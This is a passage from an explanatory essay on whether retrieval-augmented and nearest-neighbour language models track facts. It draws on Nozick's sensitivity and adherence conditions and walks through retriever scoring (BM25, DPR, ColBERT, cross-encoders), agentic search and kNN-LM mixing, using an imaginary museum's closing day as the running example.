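# Do retrieval-based language models track the facts they are asked about?

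## What would it mean for a retrieval-based language model to track a fact?

A retrieval-based language model uses a stored collection of text when it produces its output. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. It writes an answer by repeatedly choosing a word and adding it to the text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that writing. Anything the model can produce without other text in its input comes from these weights, and researchers call this its parametric memory. Training ends at some date, and later events do not change the weights.

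The obvious remedy is to let the model look things up. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) named the best-known version of this approach, usually shortened to RAG. The paper connected an already trained language model to a searchable store of text. In its experiments, the responses were more factual, more specific and more varied than those of BART, a language model without the store. Replacing the store also updated the system's answers as the world changed.

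A RAG system has two parts, a retriever and a generator. The retriever scores passages from a text collection, or corpus, against the question and returns the few that score highest. Lexical retrievers score passages by the words they share with the question. Dense retrievers represent the question and passages as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measure their similarity as a distance or an angle. The generator is a language model that reads the retrieved passages with the question and writes the answer.

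A nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, works differently. It finds stored contexts that resemble the text so far, looks up which words followed them, and mixes those words into its own prediction of the next word. Researchers often grade such predictions by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of N words the formula is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(word i | the words before it) )

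so a model that gave each word in turn a probability of one tenth would score 10. Lower is better. A low score is no guarantee of truth, though: "the museum shuts on Mondays" is a very predictable sentence, even about a museum that shuts on Tuesdays.

Suppose that museum is in an imaginary town called Harwick, and someone asks a RAG system, "On which day does the Harwick Maritime Museum shut?" The retriever compares the question with thousands of passages and returns three: the museum's visitor page, a newspaper article about its new director, and a page about a different museum in the next town. The visitor page includes the line "Open every day except Tuesday". The generator reads all three passages and writes "Tuesday".

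### Depending on the question and depending on the fact

When asked on which day admission is free, the same system outputs "Sunday". When asked which day to avoid if you want to get in, it outputs "Tuesday" again. The output changes when the meaning of the question changes, but not when only the wording does. We call this meaning-dependence. It is familiar to people who use such systems, but it does not by itself show that the answers depend on the facts.

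Suppose the museum moved its closing day to Wednesday last spring. The system could still answer the visitor's question fluently but give the old closing day, and the visitor would arrive to find the door locked. The visitor wants a system that tracks the fact, which means that its answer would be different if the fact were different, and stays right while the fact holds and only incidental things vary.

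The wording of an answer does not show whether it tracks a fact. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026), a philosophical preprint on language models, gives the example of a sentence reporting that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. A calibrated laboratory test can produce that sentence, and so can a language model that gives 3.2 because it is the kind of number that appears in such reports. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but only in the laboratory would a different amount of lead have led to a different sentence.

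### Nozick's two conditions

Philosophers worked on this difference long before there were language models, in trying to say what separates knowledge from a lucky guess. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person S knows a proposition p when four things hold. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) gives them as follows:

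1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. Both concern nearby situations other than the actual one. Sensitivity requires that S not believe p in the situations most like ours in which p is false. Adherence requires that S still believe p in nearby situations in which p remains true but small things have changed, so actually having a true belief isn't enough. For example, someone who read "closed Tuesdays" on the museum door has a true belief that fails adherence if any passing stranger could have talked them out of it.

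In *Saving Sensitivity*, Topey holds that there is compelling reason to deny adherence any importance for the theory of knowledge. But adherence seems hard to do without in a machine that people consult. A system that gives the right closing day, but stops giving it when somebody rewrites the visitor page in a friendlier tone, has a defect whether or not knowledge requires adherence. Topey also describes sensitivity as a proxy for something harder to define, a belief's responsiveness to the part of the world it is about. That responsiveness is what matters for a lookup system too.

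Nozick illustrated a problem with sensitivity using the case of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, he would have stayed away and the family would have told her that he was fine, to spare her the worry. She would have believed him well in either case, yet she knows that he is well because she is looking at him. Nozick responded by holding the method fixed. If the grandson were ill and she judged by looking, she would not believe him well.

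Whether a belief counts as sensitive can depend on where the condition mentions the method. *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives* (Zhao, 2025) changes the story so that the grandmother's eyesight is too poor to tell a sick boy from a healthy one. One version of the condition asks what she would believe if he were ill and she looked at him. She would still believe he was well, so her belief fails, as it should. A more lenient version asks only whether, if he were ill, she would hold the false belief by looking. She would not, because her family would have told her he was well instead, so her belief passes even though her eyes are useless for the task. Similarly, a generator might read passages badly but fall back on parametric memory whenever the fact is different. The lenient version would count its reading as sensitive, because the wrong answers would come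 from memory. A fair test of the lookup therefore has to keep the lookup running while the fact changes.

These conditions don't require the system to have beliefs, because "S believes that p" can be replaced with "the system answers a". Sensitivity then means that if the fact were different and the system still answered by consulting the corpus, it would not answer a. Adherence means that if the fact stayed the same and incidental things varied, it would still answer a. For practical purposes, sensitivity should require slightly more than Nozick did. A system that answered "Friday" after the move to Wednesday would satisfy his wording, but users want "Wednesday", or at least an admission that the text does not settle the matter.

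In symbols, write w for the state of the world, C(w) for the corpus as it stands in that state, R for the retriever, G for the generator with its weights fixed, and q for the question. Then

answer = G( q, R( q, C(w) ) )

and sensitivity concerns what happens to the answer when w changes in the one relevant respect. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) makes clear when such a "what if" has a definite value. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. At temperature 0 the model is, at least approximately, a function from input text to output text, so one finds out what it would have answered to a different input by giving it that input. At higher temperatures the comparison has to be between probabilities: how often the answer comes out one way with the old text and how often with the new.

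After training, w occurs in the formula only inside C, so a change in the world can reach the answer only through the corpus. Reynolds similarly distinguishes between the constraint that a model inherits from the corrected human writing in its training data and the "live" constraint that a current record can supply. He attributes both to an arrangement, meaning the model together with the records, tools and reviewers used for a given task. His notion of truth-tracking is looser than Nozick's, since he means patterned support for getting things right and sets no conditions on knowledge. Still, the arrangement is the right unit of analysis here, because a generator alone cannot respond to a closing day that changed last week.

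### From definitions of knowledge to tests

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out how one might test a language model against each. The strictest treats knowledge as true, consistent belief. The model must have high confidence in a statement p and in whatever follows from p, and it must hold nothing that implies p is false. A looser, pragmatic definition requires only that believing p lead to correct predictions on relevant matters most of the time. A third adds a justification, which a tester might find by tracing the answer to training text or by checking the model's written reasoning. A fourth requires the belief to arise from "intellectual virtue", roughly from aiming at the truth. The fifth treats knowledge as basic and unanalysable, which for a model might mean an item in some internal store, and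 gives little basis for a test.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was tested on the proposition that platypuses are mammals. It answered that they are, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By the strict standard, the model therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals. By the pragmatic standard it did, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true. It also did by the justification standard, because it could give correct reasons when asked to go step by step.

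So the answer depends on the definition, and people prefer different definitions. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know things, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes.

Their protocol for intellectual virtue comes closest to the matter of lookup. When a model takes p from text in its input, the tester should show that the text was reliable and that the model really used it. But none of the five protocols changes whether p is true. They vary the questions around a fact and leave the fact alone. (The list does include a definition under Nozick's name, but it is justified true belief. His sensitivity and adherence conditions, which on the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account replace justification, are missing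 from it.)

That omission matters because a system can be consistently right without responding to the facts at all. Topey makes the general point against rival theories that count a belief as safe if it would not easily have been false. On these theories, a person who would believe p regardless of whether it was true still has a perfectly safe belief if p holds in every nearby situation. Similarly, a program that printed "Paris" whenever a question mentioned the capital of France would do very well on accuracy, but its score would not show whether it consulted anything.

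### When a backup hides the cause

Tracking theories have a weakness that applies almost unchanged to machines. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* presents thirteen counterexamples to Nozick, and the most relevant one here concerns backup causes. Somebody throws a rock and breaks a window, but if they hadn't, a bird would have flown into the glass and broken it. The rock caused the break, even though the window would have broken without it. Philosophers call this preemption. The grandmother's case has the same structure, with the family's kind lie as the backup cause.

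Holding the method fixed rules out the bird as a backup, but not a second person with a second rock. Barrington argues that the same problem arises for any method, and that Nozick has no principled way to say what the method is. The grandmother's method could be eyesight, looking at her grandson, or looking at things twenty feet away. A broad definition allows backups of the same kind. If the boy were ill, he might be sitting with a book, and she would look at him and think he was well. A definition as narrow as "watching him zip around" doesn't allow the evidence to change, and then no belief could count as sensitive.

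The Harwick corpus could also contain two pages that give Tuesday as the closing day, the museum's own and one from the tourist board. If the generator takes its answer from the museum's page and an experimenter changes that page to Wednesday, the generator may take the day from the tourist board's page instead and still answer "Tuesday". The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the museum's page had no influence. It is also hard, again, to say what counts as the same method. "Answering from retrieved text" lets the generator switch to the second page, while "answering from a passage with the word Tuesday in it" does not let the day vary. A sensible compromise is to keep the retriever, the generator and its weights fixed and change the fact everywhere it appears in the corpus. This is a choice made for testing, and others are defensible.

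The paper's other counterexamples challenge tracking as a definition of knowledge. Most of them don't matter here, because the issue is whether answers respond to facts, not whether they count as knowledge. One that does matter involves a swimmer who wrongly believes that sharks naturally have hooked fins and dolphins straight ones. A government has secretly recut the fins of both so that they now match her belief. Her beliefs about sharks come out right because her mistake and the recutting cancel out. A system's answers could be right by the same kind of accident, and checking only the final answers would not reveal it.

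Both problems are reasons to look for a chain of dependences rather than a single dependence from end to end. Barrington notes that David Lewis, whose theory of causation resembles Nozick's theory of knowledge, handled preemption this way. The chain is easy to write down for a lookup system.

### The chain from fact to answer

fact → text in the corpus → selected passage → answer

In Harwick, the trustees choose Tuesday, someone enters it on the visitor page, and a copy of the page goes into the corpus. The retriever returns that copy, and the generator writes "Tuesday". There are three links here, from the trustees' decision to the corpus, from the corpus to the retrieved text, and from the retrieved text to the answer. Any one of them can fail while the other two hold, and the system will still give different answers to different questions.

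The corpus can be out of date. Suppose that in April a museum changes its closing day to Wednesday, but the corpus contains a copy of the museum's web page from March. The retriever finds the right page and the generator reads it correctly. The system gives separate answers to questions about closing days, free admission and parking, but the closing day is wrong. No part of the software has malfunctioned, but whoever maintains the corpus has not updated it. Whether the system tracks the fact therefore depends on whether we count that person's work as part of the system.

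A strict test of tracking may be too harsh on stale information. Zhao discusses a man who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute that has never failed and believes, a moment later, that the bag is in the basement. He would believe the same if it had snagged on the way down, so his belief fails on the reading of sensitivity that catches the grandmother's poor eyesight, although most people would grant that he knows. A corpus refreshed every night is similar. It will miss a burst pipe that shuts the museum this afternoon, but it would be odd to conclude that it tracks nothing. A test of tracking therefore has to specify which changes the system should reflect, and how quickly.

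The retriever can also return a passage on the right topic with the wrong fact. The corpus now has the April page, but the best-scoring passage describes the museum's reading room, which shuts on Mondays, so the system answers "Monday". When asked about free admission, it finds a passage about free admission, so its selection does depend on the question, but it misses the passage that contains this fact. Reynolds lists other ways lookup can fail, including a passage that resembles the question only in wording and a passage boundary that cuts a record in half. The Harwick page, for example, might break after "open every day except". He calls such lookup decorative because the record is nominally present but contributes nothing.

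Finally, the generator can answer from memory. It may have the right passage, which gives Wednesday as the closing day, and still write "Monday" because so many museums in its training text close on Mondays. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models (2024)* examined ATLAS, a language model trained to work with retrieved text, and suggests that because the passages ATLAS saw in training varied widely in quality, it had to learn to rely on parametric knowledge when they were poor. That helps when the passage is poor, but when the passage is good, it stops the answer from depending on the passage. Nobody notices as long as the remembered answer happens to be true. If the Harwick museum did close on Mondays, the generator would have the right page and give the correct answer, but the page would not have influenced that answer.

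### Four edits

A system that tracks a fact and one that doesn't can give the same answer, so telling them apart requires changing something and observing the effect. Researchers have mostly tried four kinds of change. The examples assume that the corpus gives Tuesday as the answer.

| Edit | In Harwick | What a fact-tracking system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | "Which day should I avoid if I want to get in?" | Still answer "Tuesday" |
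| Change the question's meaning | "On which day is admission free?" | Answer the new question |
| Change the fact in the text | Every passage that gives the closing day now has Wednesday | Answer "Wednesday" |
| Change only the style of the text | The visitor page becomes longer, chattier or more formal, and the closing day stays | Still answer "Tuesday" |

Rewording the question and changing its meaning both test meaning-dependence, and a system with any of the three breaks above can pass both tests. A question with a new meaning may still have the old answer, so if the museum café also shuts on Tuesdays, repeating "Tuesday" is not a failure. Changing the fact in the text is the test of sensitivity. Changing the style tests adherence, and rewording the question also bears on it.

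Editing the fact in the corpus changes the text but not the world. If a system's answer changes from "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" when an experimenter rewrites the corpus, its retriever and generator respond to the text, but the experiment hasn't tested whether the corpus reflects changes in the world. The new answer would also be false in the real Harwick. The expected behaviour is less clear when the altered passage contradicts other passages, or when the new value is absurd. For example, it would be reasonable for a system to reject a passage saying that a museum closes on the 31st of February.

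The result of a fact edit should also be compared with that of a style edit, because changing a fact also changes the wording, and the generator might be reacting to the wording alone. Suppose the answer changes in 80 of 100 trials when the fact changes. If it changes in 5 of 100 when only the style changes, the system is responding to facts. If it changes in 60, most of the 80 changes may be due to instability, and the experimenter should check how many of those 80 answers match the new fact.

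## How does a retrieval-augmented model choose the passages it reads?

An edit to the Harwick visitor page can affect the answer only if the generator reads that page. A typical RAG system selects what the generator reads in several steps. It splits its documents into passages, indexes them, and scores them against the question. It often rescores the best candidates with a slower model. It then places the highest-scoring passages in the prompt, which is the text the generator reads before it writes.

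### Splitting and indexing

In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) described DPR, the retriever that the original RAG system used. Their corpus was the English Wikipedia of December 2018. They cut each article into 100-word blocks, which made 21,015,324 passages, and put the article's title in front of each one. The title helps identify what a passage is about, since a phrase like "open every day except Tuesday" could describe any museum. Fixed-length blocks gave better results than natural paragraphs, and overlapping the blocks brought no advantage.

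Before cutting the articles into passages, they ran a program that removes tables, lists and infoboxes (the panels of key data beside an article). That makes sense for a corpus of prose, but opening hours often appear in such tables, and a retriever can't find facts that are missing from the passages.

A lexical retriever needs an index that lists the passages containing each word, while DPR's dense index holds an embedding of every passage. Building the lexical index took about 30 minutes. Computing the embeddings took 8.8 hours on eight GPUs, and arranging them for fast search took another 8.5 hours. When the visitor page changes, somebody has to run the new text through the encoder, or the retriever will keep matching questions against the old page.

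### Scoring by shared words

The standard lexical formula is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025), a paper on a RAG system for students, gives it in this common form, for a query Q made up of words q₁, q₂ and so on, and a passage d:

BM25(Q, d) = Σ IDF(qᵢ) · f(qᵢ, d) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(qᵢ, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl) )

IDF(qᵢ) = log( (N − n(qᵢ) + 0.5) / (n(qᵢ) + 0.5) + 1 )

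The sum runs over the words of the query, and f(qᵢ, d) is the number of times the word qᵢ occurs in the passage d. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. It is calculated from N, the number of passages in the corpus, and n(qᵢ), the number that contain the word. Among 21 million passages, a word that occurs in 100 of them has an IDF of about 12, and a word that occurs in half of them has an IDF of about 0.7.

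The constant k₁, typically 1.5, limits the effect of repetition. In a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, two occurrences by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and the factor always stays below 2.5. The constant b, typically 0.75, adjusts for the passage's length, |d|, relative to the corpus average, avgdl. In a passage twice the average length, a single occurrence multiplies the IDF by only 0.69. Setting b to 0 removes this adjustment.

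The BM25 formula therefore makes a passage's score depend on surface features such as length and word choice. If somebody rewrites the visitor page at greater length, or replaces "shut" with "closed", the page's score for the same question changes even though the closing day is the same.

### Scoring by meaning

A dense retriever is meant to see past such differences in wording. DPR has two encoders, one for questions and one for passages, and for this reason people call the design a dual encoder. Both are copies of BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, and each produces an embedding of 768 numbers. The score is the inner product of the two embeddings, which one gets by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

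sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Other systems use the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. In either case the passage's embedding doesn't depend on the question, so the system can compute it in advance.

The encoders have to learn which embeddings should lie close together. Each training example has a question q, a passage p⁺ that counts as relevant (the positive), and several passages p₁⁻, p₂⁻ and so on that count as irrelevant (the negatives). Training lowers this quantity, known as a contrastive loss:

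L = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ⁻)) ) ]

The fraction is the positive's share of the total, and the loss falls as that share grows. Each training step pulls the positive towards the question and pushes the negatives away, with the strongest push on those that score highest.

Most negatives need little extra computation because they are reused from other questions. Karpukhin and colleagues processed 128 questions at a time and used the positives of the other 127 as negatives for each. Nearly all of those passages are about unrelated topics, so they teach the encoders little about fine distinctions. The team therefore added a "hard negative" for each question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. On the development set of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, this raised the share of questions with an answer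 among the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%. Hard negatives probably help because they tend to share the question's topic and so force the model to learn finer features, as *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) suggests.

The labels are imprecise. Three of the five datasets came with questions and answers but no passages, so the team labeled as positive the passage that BM25 ranked highest among those containing the answer. For the Harwick question, a passage about a lecture the museum held "last Tuesday" could qualify. *RocketQA* (2020) points out that annotators are also likely to miss relevant passages, so some passages labeled negative do answer the question.

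### What the loss rewards

Suppose the Harwick question is in the training data with the visitor page as its positive. Training raises the page's score because a person or a rule labelled it relevant, whether or not the museum really shuts on Tuesdays. If the corpus also contains an outdated copy that gives Monday as the closing day, that copy's score will probably rise too unless it is among the negatives, because the two texts are almost identical and nothing else in the formula would lower its score.

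The outdated copy could be used as a hard negative, since it shares the question's words but lacks the word "Tuesday". The encoders might then learn to score passages that say "Tuesday" higher for this question. This would give the retriever a parametric memory of its own, and because its weights, like the generator's, are fixed after training, it would keep favoring "Tuesday" after the museum moved its closing day to Wednesday.

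The loss doesn't depend on whether a passage is true, but this isn't obviously a defect. To track the closing day, a system needs a retriever that returns the visitor page whichever day the page gives. Otherwise, the retriever might stop returning the page when the day changes to Wednesday. Ignoring truth becomes a problem when the corpus contains two versions of a fact, because relevance is no basis for choosing the true one.

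The usual measure of success has the same gap. Karpukhin and colleagues counted a search as successful if any of the top passages contained the answer. With 20 passages, DPR succeeded on 78.4% of the Natural Questions test set and BM25 on 59.1%. On SQuAD, whose questions annotators wrote while looking at the passage, BM25 did better than DPR, with 68.8% to 63.2%, probably because the questions reuse many of the passage's words. Separate experiments are needed to measure how far retrievers favour passages for their facts or for surface features.

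### Three passages, two rankings

A small example shows the difference between the two methods. The question is again "On which day does the Harwick Maritime Museum shut?", and the passages and all the scores below are invented. In this example, the passages have average length, k₁ is 1.5, and the IDF values are 6 for "Harwick", 5 for "maritime", 4 for "shut", 2 for "museum" and 1 for "day". The other words in the question are ignored.

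| Passage | BM25 score | Dense score (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor page: "Harwick Maritime Museum: open every day except Tuesday." | 14.0 (second) | 0.71 (first) |
| Newspaper: "The Harwick Maritime Museum will shut its east gallery for repairs, the museum said." | 17.9 (first) | 0.55 (third) |
| Next town: "Saltby Museum: closed on Mondays." | 2.0 (third) | 0.64 (second) |

BM25 puts the newspaper article first because it contains "shut" and has "museum" twice. The dense retriever puts the visitor page first because "open every day except" is close in meaning to a question about closing. But it puts the passage about the wrong museum second, because that passage is also about a museum's closing day and the town's name is only a small part of what the embedding has to represent.

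Real systems make both kinds of error. When Karpukhin and colleagues asked for the body of water between England and Ireland, BM25's top passage was about British cycling and named both countries, while DPR found the article on the Irish Sea. When they asked who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 found a passage naming the actor, but DPR returned the page of a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl.

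### Comparing word by word

A single embedding has to serve every question that anyone might later ask about a passage, whether about closing days, ticket prices or parking. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, kept more of the detail by storing one embedding for each token, meaning each word or piece of a word. The question gets one embedding per token as well, and the score is

S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ E(qᵢ) · E(dⱼ)

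The system finds the passage token most similar to each question token, then adds up these similarities to score the passage. This is called late interaction because the question and passage are compared only after each has been encoded separately. In the example, "Harwick" has an exact match on the visitor page, but its closest match on the other museum's page is "Saltby", which lowers that page's score. The newspaper article might still score well, because the formula picks each best match separately and does not check how the matched words fit together. The method is still in use, and *ColBERT-Zero* (2026) is about how best to pre-train such models.

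A cross-encoder goes further by reading the question and the passage as one text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a score that amounts to

s(q, d) = W · Enc(q, d)₀ + b

where Enc(q, d)₀ is the vector the encoder produces at a marker in front of the joined text, and training sets W and b (which has nothing to do with the b in BM25). Inside the encoder, the representation of every word can depend on every other word on both sides. A cross-encoder can therefore use the fact that what shuts in the newspaper article is the east gallery, and that the question wants a day. Separate embeddings can't make that comparison, because the encoder fixed the article's embedding before the question existed.

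A cross-encoder needs one full run for every pair of question and passage, which would mean 21 million runs per question on DPR's corpus. Systems therefore use cross-encoders to rerank a short list from a method that needs less computation. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019), BM25 retrieves the candidates, for example a thousand, and BERT scores each of them together with the question. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition to match social-media claims with scientific publications, reranks the top 50 results of a dense retriever and keeps five.

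A reranker can't recover passages that the first search missed. In *DuReader_retrieval* (2022), a Chinese benchmark, reranking BM25's top 50 results raised one score for their order from 21.03 to 56.80, but the score for the fifty as a whole stayed at 70.00. With a dense first search, that score was 91.33. Reading the question and passage together also doesn't guarantee that a reranker attends to meaning. Earlier work reviewed in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) found signs that exact word matches influence BERT rerankers too. And because rerankers also learn from relevance labels, they can score a passage that answers the question falsely as highly as one that answers it correctly.

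### From the ranking to the prompt

The original RAG system used no reranker. As *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* describes it, the system joined the question to each of the top passages separately, had the generator work out the probability of an answer from each pair, and took a weighted sum. For question x, answer y and passages z, one of its two variants computes

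P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where P(z | x) comes from the retriever's score. Suppose the visitor page has a weight of 0.6 and leads the generator to "Tuesday" with probability 0.9, while the Saltby page has a weight of 0.4 and leads to it with probability 0.1. The answer "Tuesday" then gets 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. The ranking here affects the answer twice, by choosing the passages and by weighting them.

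The developers trained the question encoder and the generator together on questions with known answers, without labels for the passages. This penalises wrong facts indirectly, because a passage that leads the generator away from the known answer increases the loss, and training then reduces that passage's weight. However, training uses only answers that were correct at the time, and it favours any passage that helps the generator produce them, whether or not the passage states the fact.

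Many later systems put several passages into one prompt, and the generator determines how much each one affects the answer. Because prompt space is limited, these systems also limit how much text they include. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, recorded systems that received three documents per search, each cut off after 512 tokens. If the Harwick page gives the closing day at the bottom, after a long history of the building, the generator will not receive that fact even when the retriever chooses the right page.

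### When the model does the searching

The 2020 design searches once, using the user's question as the query. Many systems from 2025 and 2026 let the language model run the search itself, which researchers call agentic search. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes a typical process in which the model breaks a complex request into parts, issues a query for each, checks the results for gaps and searches again with a reformulated query. The model might first search for "Harwick Maritime Museum closing day", find a page from several years ago, and then search for "Harwick museum new opening hours".

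In *SearchSkill* (2026), the model has a history hₜ at step t, which consists of the question, its earlier actions and the passages it has received. It uses this history to choose whether to answer or issue a query uₜ. If it issues a query, the retriever returns passages eₜ = R(uₜ), and the query and passages are added to the history for the next step. In *Agentic-R* (2026), the loop ends when the model judges that it has enough information. The algorithm in *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) also caps the number of turns.

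The model can also answer without searching. Pezzuti and colleagues logged the searches made by two versions of Search-R1, a small open system trained by trial and error to issue queries, on about 7,400 questions that need facts from more than one article. With BM25 as the retriever, the version with 7 billion weights issued about 21,700 searches, while the version with 3 billion issued only 284 and so answered at least 96% of the questions without looking anything up. Editing the corpus could not have changed those answers.

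Larger models search much more and narrow down the documents later in the process. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave language models three tools built on BM25. One searches and stores up to 1,000 ranked documents but shows only excerpts from the top five, another shows more of the stored ranking, and the last opens a document. They tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 hard questions and a fixed corpus of about 100,000 long documents, and recorded how far the documents needed for each answer got through these steps.

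| Model | Search returned it | Model saw an excerpt | Model opened or cited it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.7% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 43.3% | 30.4% | 69.8% |

With GPT-5.5, search missed about 5% of the needed documents. Another 21% were in the stored rankings, but the model never saw any of their text. A deeper search doesn't solve this. When GPT-5.4 could store 1,000 results per search instead of five, the share of needed documents that search returned rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share the model saw never exceeded 74.7%. The model doesn't always need to open a document, since an excerpt can be enough to answer from.

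The scoring formula still matters in such a system. On 100 of the questions, changing BM25's constants from the software's defaults (k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4) to values suited to long documents (k₁ = 25, b = 1) raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%. But the language model now does much of the selection by writing the queries and picking what to open. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) proposes giving the model still more control by having it write a short program that specifies how to retrieve, rerank and extract text. The software runs the whole program before the model reads the result.

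This gives parametric memory a second way to influence the answer. Hsu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes put remembered names into their queries. When such a guess failed, GPT-5.5 tended to return to the original clues, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching based on the same weak guess. A model that half remembers that the Harwick museum closes on Mondays might search for "Harwick museum closed Mondays", and BM25 would rank passages containing "Mondays" higher. Memory would then have helped to choose the passage that supplied the answer.

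Agentic search also complicates the tests. In a system that searches once, an experimenter can change Tuesday to Wednesday in one passage, keep the other passages the same, and see how the generator responds. In an agentic system, the edit can change the model's next query, and with it everything the model reads afterwards. A different answer might then be due to the edited passage or to another page that only the new query retrieved.

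## How does a nearest-neighbour language model choose its neighbours, and does it match meaning or wording?

Tracing an answer back to one passage is hard in an agentic system but much easier in a nearest-neighbour language model. The model mixes the stored words into its own prediction through a single sum with a fixed weight, without writing queries or reading passages. Anyone who can run the system can therefore calculate how much the stored text contributed.

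Most of the experiments below date from 2019 to 2024, and even their largest models are small by 2026 standards. The results are therefore better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how current products behave.

### Keys, values and a weighted vote

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained language model once over a text collection and saved a key and a value at every position. The key is a "hidden state", a list of 1,024 numbers that the model computes internally from the words so far, and the value is the next word. For example, the sentence "Open every day except Tuesday" gives an entry whose key represents "Open every day except" and whose value is "Tuesday", plus an entry for each earlier word. Together, the entries form the datastore, which held 103 million of them for WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles.

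To predict the word after a new text x, the model computes the hidden state of x and finds the k stored keys nearest to it (1,024 in the main experiments). Each neighbour gets the weight exp(−d), where d is the squared distance between its key and the hidden state of x. Neighbours that share a next word y pool their weights:

p_kNN(y | x) = ( Σ exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours with next word y ) / ( Σ exp(−dᵢ) over all neighbours )

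The final prediction mixes this with p_LM, the prediction of the original model without the datastore, or base model:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

Suppose the text so far is "The company has its head office in". The three nearest neighbours have d = 1, 2 and 3, and their next words are Paris, Lyon and Paris. The weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.553. Paris therefore gets (0.368 + 0.050) / 0.553 = 0.755 and Lyon gets 0.245. The base model prefers Lyon, with 0.5 against 0.2 for Paris. Which city wins depends on λ:

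| λ | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no retrieval) | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.339 | 0.436 |
| 0.65 | 0.561 | 0.334 |

The model's answer switches from Lyon to Paris at λ ≈ 0.37. At λ = 0.65, Paris has a probability of 0.561, of which the neighbours supply 0.491 and the base model 0.070. The top row gives the prediction without retrieval, so comparing the other rows with it shows the causal effect of the lookup on this word. At λ = 0.25 the lookup changed the probabilities but the answer was still Lyon, while at 0.65 it changed the answer to Paris.

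Editing a fact is also unusually clean here. A key depends only on the words before the value. If somebody changes "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in the stored sentence, the key for "Open every day except" stays as it was, and only the value changes. The lookup finds the same entry at the same distance, and its weight goes to "Wednesday". (This works only where the fact comes last. In "On Tuesdays the museum is closed", the day is part of the key for "closed".)

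The edit may still not change the answer. Even if all the neighbours have the same next word, that word can overtake the base model's most probable word only if the gap between their base-model probabilities is smaller than λ / (1 − λ), where λ is the weight given to the neighbours. At λ = 0.25 the limit is one third. Suppose the base model gives the Harwick closing day as "Monday" with probability 0.6 and "Wednesday" with 0.1. If all the neighbours have "Wednesday", its probability rises to 0.325, but "Monday" still has 0.45. When λ is above 0.5, a word shared by all the neighbours always becomes the most probable.

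Khandelwal and colleagues chose λ, the weight given to the retrieved neighbours, to minimise perplexity. On WikiText-103, with the model's own training text as the datastore, the best value was 0.25. For a model trained on Wikipedia and tested on books, with a datastore of books, it was 0.65. That datastore lowered the perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47 without changing the model's weights, although a model trained on books reached 11.89. This procedure does not check whether λ is high enough for a changed fact in the datastore to alter the model's prediction.

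### What makes two contexts near

The base model learned its hidden states by predicting next words, so two contexts probably end up close when similar words tend to follow them. This is not quite the same as sharing a meaning or a wording. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of", which differ in wording but have nearly the same continuations. But "France's capital is" and "France's largest city is" could also end up close, since Paris follows both. The same closeness would cause errors for Australia, whose capital is not its largest city.

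How much retrieval helps depends on where in the network the key comes from. On the validation text, which researchers use to choose settings, the base model had a perplexity of 17.96. Keys from the model's final output lowered it to 17.07, while keys from slightly earlier in the last layer lowered it to 16.06. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the earlier state does more to represent the context and the later one more to predict the next word.

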